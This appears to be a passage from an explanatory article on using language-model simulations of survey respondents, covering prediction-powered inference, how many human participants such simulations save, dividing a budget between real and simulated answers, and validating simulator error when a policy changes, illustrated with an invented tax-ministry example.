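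One of their examples shows how a replication rate can mislead. In the large replication project by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of effects that weren't significant among people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be no evidence that people would show the effect.

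High accuracy about individuals can mislead too. In an invented experiment, 50 out of 100 people support the tax without reading a letter from the ministry, and 55 out of another 100 support it after reading one. A simulator predicts 90 people correctly in each group. Its errors in the first group cancel out, so it predicts 50 supporters. In the second, it counts ten opponents as supporters, so it predicts 65. The letter appears to raise support by 15 points instead of 5, and simulating more people would only make the ministry more confident in the wrong figure.

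Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI labels for documents were 90 percent accurate, but estimates based on them had a bias of roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the truth only about 40 percent of the time. They attribute the simulation to a 2024 preprint by Egami and colleagues. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, a 2023 conference paper by Egami, Hinck and colleagues from the same team, confirms the 40 percent figure. But it calls the bias only "substantial" and plots it in standardised units, so the 30 percent may not mean that an effect of 10 points would be estimated as 13. The simulation also didn't test simulated people. At the same accuracy, the bias could be much larger elsewhere, or absent, depending on which cases the model gets wrong.

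*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) divides such failures into bias and ignored uncertainty. The delivery trial's narrow first-day interval is an example of the second.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) conclude that simulated subjects should amplify a human sample, not fully replace it. Replacing people would be safe only if the simulation's errors didn't affect the quantity of interest. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be sure of that would no longer need the simulation.

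### How many people does a simulation save?

The original formula gives the simulated answers full weight, which can make an estimate less precise. If simulated and real answers vary equally and have a correlation below 0.5, the correction adds more noise than it removes. A later version therefore includes a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (average simulated answer of the others − average simulated answer of the participants)

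This remains unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as the human answers alone. With the best λ, n people provide as much information as

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

people would without a simulation. Here ρ is the correlation between individuals' simulated and real answers. The table applies the formula to a survey of 1,000 people with unlimited simulated answers.

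| Correlation between simulated and real answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new questions had a correlation of about 0.2, so a researcher using them would need about 4 percent fewer participants. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 by the formula above. In another study, which used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent.

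These gains depend on predicting which individuals will answer differently from others, so they look small beside GPT-4's success at predicting average effects in survey experiments. Better models should increase the gains, but people's own inconsistency, measured in Park's two-week retest, limits by how much.

Predictions reduce the need for human data more when the input data largely determine the right answer. With predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, or 58 percent fewer. When they studied the link between income and private health insurance among Californians, using predictions from a conventional machine-learning model, they needed 5,569 people instead of 6,653, or 16 percent fewer.

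### Dividing a budget

An experiment compares two groups, which gives a researcher more ways to use simulated answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive several estimators that are unbiased even in small samples, as long as the researcher assigns treatments at random and draws the people and the simulated participants from the same population. The table summarises advice from *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, the guide to their software.

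| Estimator | Simulated answers per person | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | None | No predictions are available |
| PPI++ (one weight) | One | Predictions are about equally good in both groups |
| Doubly tuned (a weight for each group) | One | Predictions are better in one group |
| Doubly tuned difference in predictions | Two | Each simulated person's two answers tend to be high or low together |

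In the last method, every simulated person answers both with and without the treatment. A simulated citizen who dislikes all taxes will give low answers both times, so the dislike cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. If the two answers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance from the simulated side to a quarter of what it would be if each simulated person answered only once. This method doesn't reduce the noise from having few human participants, which is usually the larger problem.

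In the guide's example, the budget is $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. Spending the whole budget on human answers pays for 1,000 participants and gives a standard error of 0.0595. The guide recommends recruiting 970 people instead and spending the remaining $150 on two answers from each of 7,500 simulated participants. This reduces the standard error to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without the simulated answers.

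That is an excellent return on $150, but the data are artificial. Van Loon and Kanopka made each "prediction" by adding random noise to the person's own answer, so predictions and answers correlate at about 0.77 in the treated group and 0.64 in the control group. If the correlation were 0.2, the 970 people would give at most the precision of 1,010 (970 ÷ 0.96), hardly more than the 1,000 the ministry could have recruited without a simulation.

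They recommend running a pilot study to estimate the quality of the predictions before dividing the budget. In their sample workflow, the pilot has 100 people. If the true correlation is 0.2, a pilot of that size could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Buying too many simulated answers wastes little money because they are so cheap. Recruiting too few people because the pilot's estimate was too high would be a worse mistake.

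### When the error changes with the policy

Now suppose the ministry wants to know how many people would support the tax if it included a rebate. It simulates their answers and applies the correction it learned from the survey about the current version.

| Support for the tax | Current version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Simulation with the old correction | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
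| Real people | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

The simulator's error has grown from 10 to 15 points, perhaps because simulated citizens always take the rebate into account while many real people overlook it. The old correction therefore gives 60 percent when the truth is 55. The Lucas critique applies to the correction too, because the average error is a relationship fitted to answers given under the old policy.

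The correction also doesn't improve the predicted change. Subtracting 10 points from both figures leaves the difference between them at 10 points, twice the real difference. If the ministry mainly wants to know how much a rebate would increase support, the survey it paid for can't affect the answer.

The confidence interval does not reflect this error. With 1,000 participants, 10,000 simulated citizens and a correlation of 0.2, the original method gives an interval of about 56 to 64 percent for the new version, which excludes the true figure. Surveying more people about the current version would only narrow the interval around 60 percent.

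The ministry could instead ask a few hundred people about the new version. This would restore the guarantee for what people say, but not for what they would do once the tax takes effect. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether, once researchers have enough human answers to estimate the error reliably, those answers would be enough by themselves. Given the savings at realistic correlations, they often would be.

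### Holding out conditions instead of people

Developers often test a simulator on randomly chosen people whose answers they left out of its training. This shows whether it can predict other people under the same conditions, but not how much the error changes between conditions, because every condition in the test also appears in the training data.

In this example, with invented numbers, the ministry has large surveys about five earlier taxes. If it corrects the simulation of each tax with answers from half of that survey's participants and tests the result on the other half, almost no error remains. The table shows a harder test, in which the correction for each tax is the average correction from the other four.

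| Tax | Simulator's error | Correction from the other taxes | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | +10 points | −10 | 0 |
| Plastic bags | +4 | −11.5 | −7.5 |
| Flights | +15 | −8.75 | +6.25 |
| Parking | +8 | −10.5 | −2.5 |
| Heating fuel | +13 | −9.25 | +3.75 |

The remaining error averages 4 points, ignoring signs, and for plastic bags the correction makes the estimate worse. For a new tax, the expected squared error is roughly

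b² + s²/n

where b measures how much the simulator's error varies from one tax to another. Surveying more people about the old taxes reduces only the second term. A random hold-out measures only that term, so the simulator looks more reliable the more people the ministry surveys.

Counterfactual validation, as in the tests with unfamiliar shopping assistants, holds out a whole condition from the training data. A researcher also has to remove close variants of that condition, or the test will be too easy. Kolluri's fine-tuned models, for instance, came much closer to people's answers on new conditions of familiar studies than on new studies. But similar wording does not always mean similar conditions, as the results for reworded scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* show.

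Such tests are uncommon. Hullman and colleagues report that only one of the 53 studies reviewed by Anthis and colleagues compared a model's predictions for novel scenarios with human predictions. In a 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman wrote that models may do well at filling in missing survey answers, but that we shouldn't necessarily expect them to do well on new scenarios. Random hold-outs mostly test how well models fill in missing answers.

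### Can a ministry bound the error?

Held-out conditions can bound the error if the ministry assumes that the new tax resembles the old ones. Suppose all six taxes are effectively random draws from the same list of possible taxes. The new tax's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the six, from smallest to largest, so there is a two-in-three chance that it lies between the smallest and largest earlier errors, 4 and 15 points. If the simulation predicts 70 percent support, an error in that range would put real support between 55 and 66 percent.

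With k earlier taxes, the chance is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so a 95 percent guarantee would require 39. Few ministries have surveys about 39 comparable taxes, but a chatbot developer could test 39 versions of an assistant with real users. The guarantee would then cover further versions drawn from the same list, but not a new kind of assistant.

Other methods deal with a known change in who is being asked. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to this case by weighting more heavily the participants whose characteristics are more common in the new population. In one test, they made the second population 80 percent women, and the method's confidence interval still contained the true relationship between age and income. The method assumes that people with the same characteristics would answer the same way in both populations. The Lucas critique warns against making this kind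 of assumption when the policy changes.

Treating the policy as one more characteristic doesn't solve the problem. Each participant's weight is

share of such people in the new population ÷ share of such people in the old one

and nobody in the old population has answered under the new policy, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues (2025) that remains valid if either the weights or a model of people's answers is correct. This is useful when a survey has too many students, for example. But with data from only the old policy, the ministry can't check that a model of people's answers will be correct under the new one.

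*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes using calibrated simulations only after they pass several checks, including an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a tolerable error in advance, say 3 points, and the simulation passes only if the human data rule out a larger error. This is stricter than checking that there is no significant difference, because a small survey can miss a real one. But a simulation that passes for the current tax could still fail for the new one, so the ministry would need human answers about both.

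If the ministry can't get human answers about the new version, it can at least calculate how much the simulator's error would have to change to reverse its decision. Suppose it will introduce the new version only if most people support it. The corrected estimate is 60 percent, so the decision would be wrong only if the error had grown from 10 points to 20 or more. The error was no more than 15 points for any of the five earlier taxes. In the example, the error for the new version was 15 points, so the ministry would overestimate support by 5 points but still be right that a majority was in favour.
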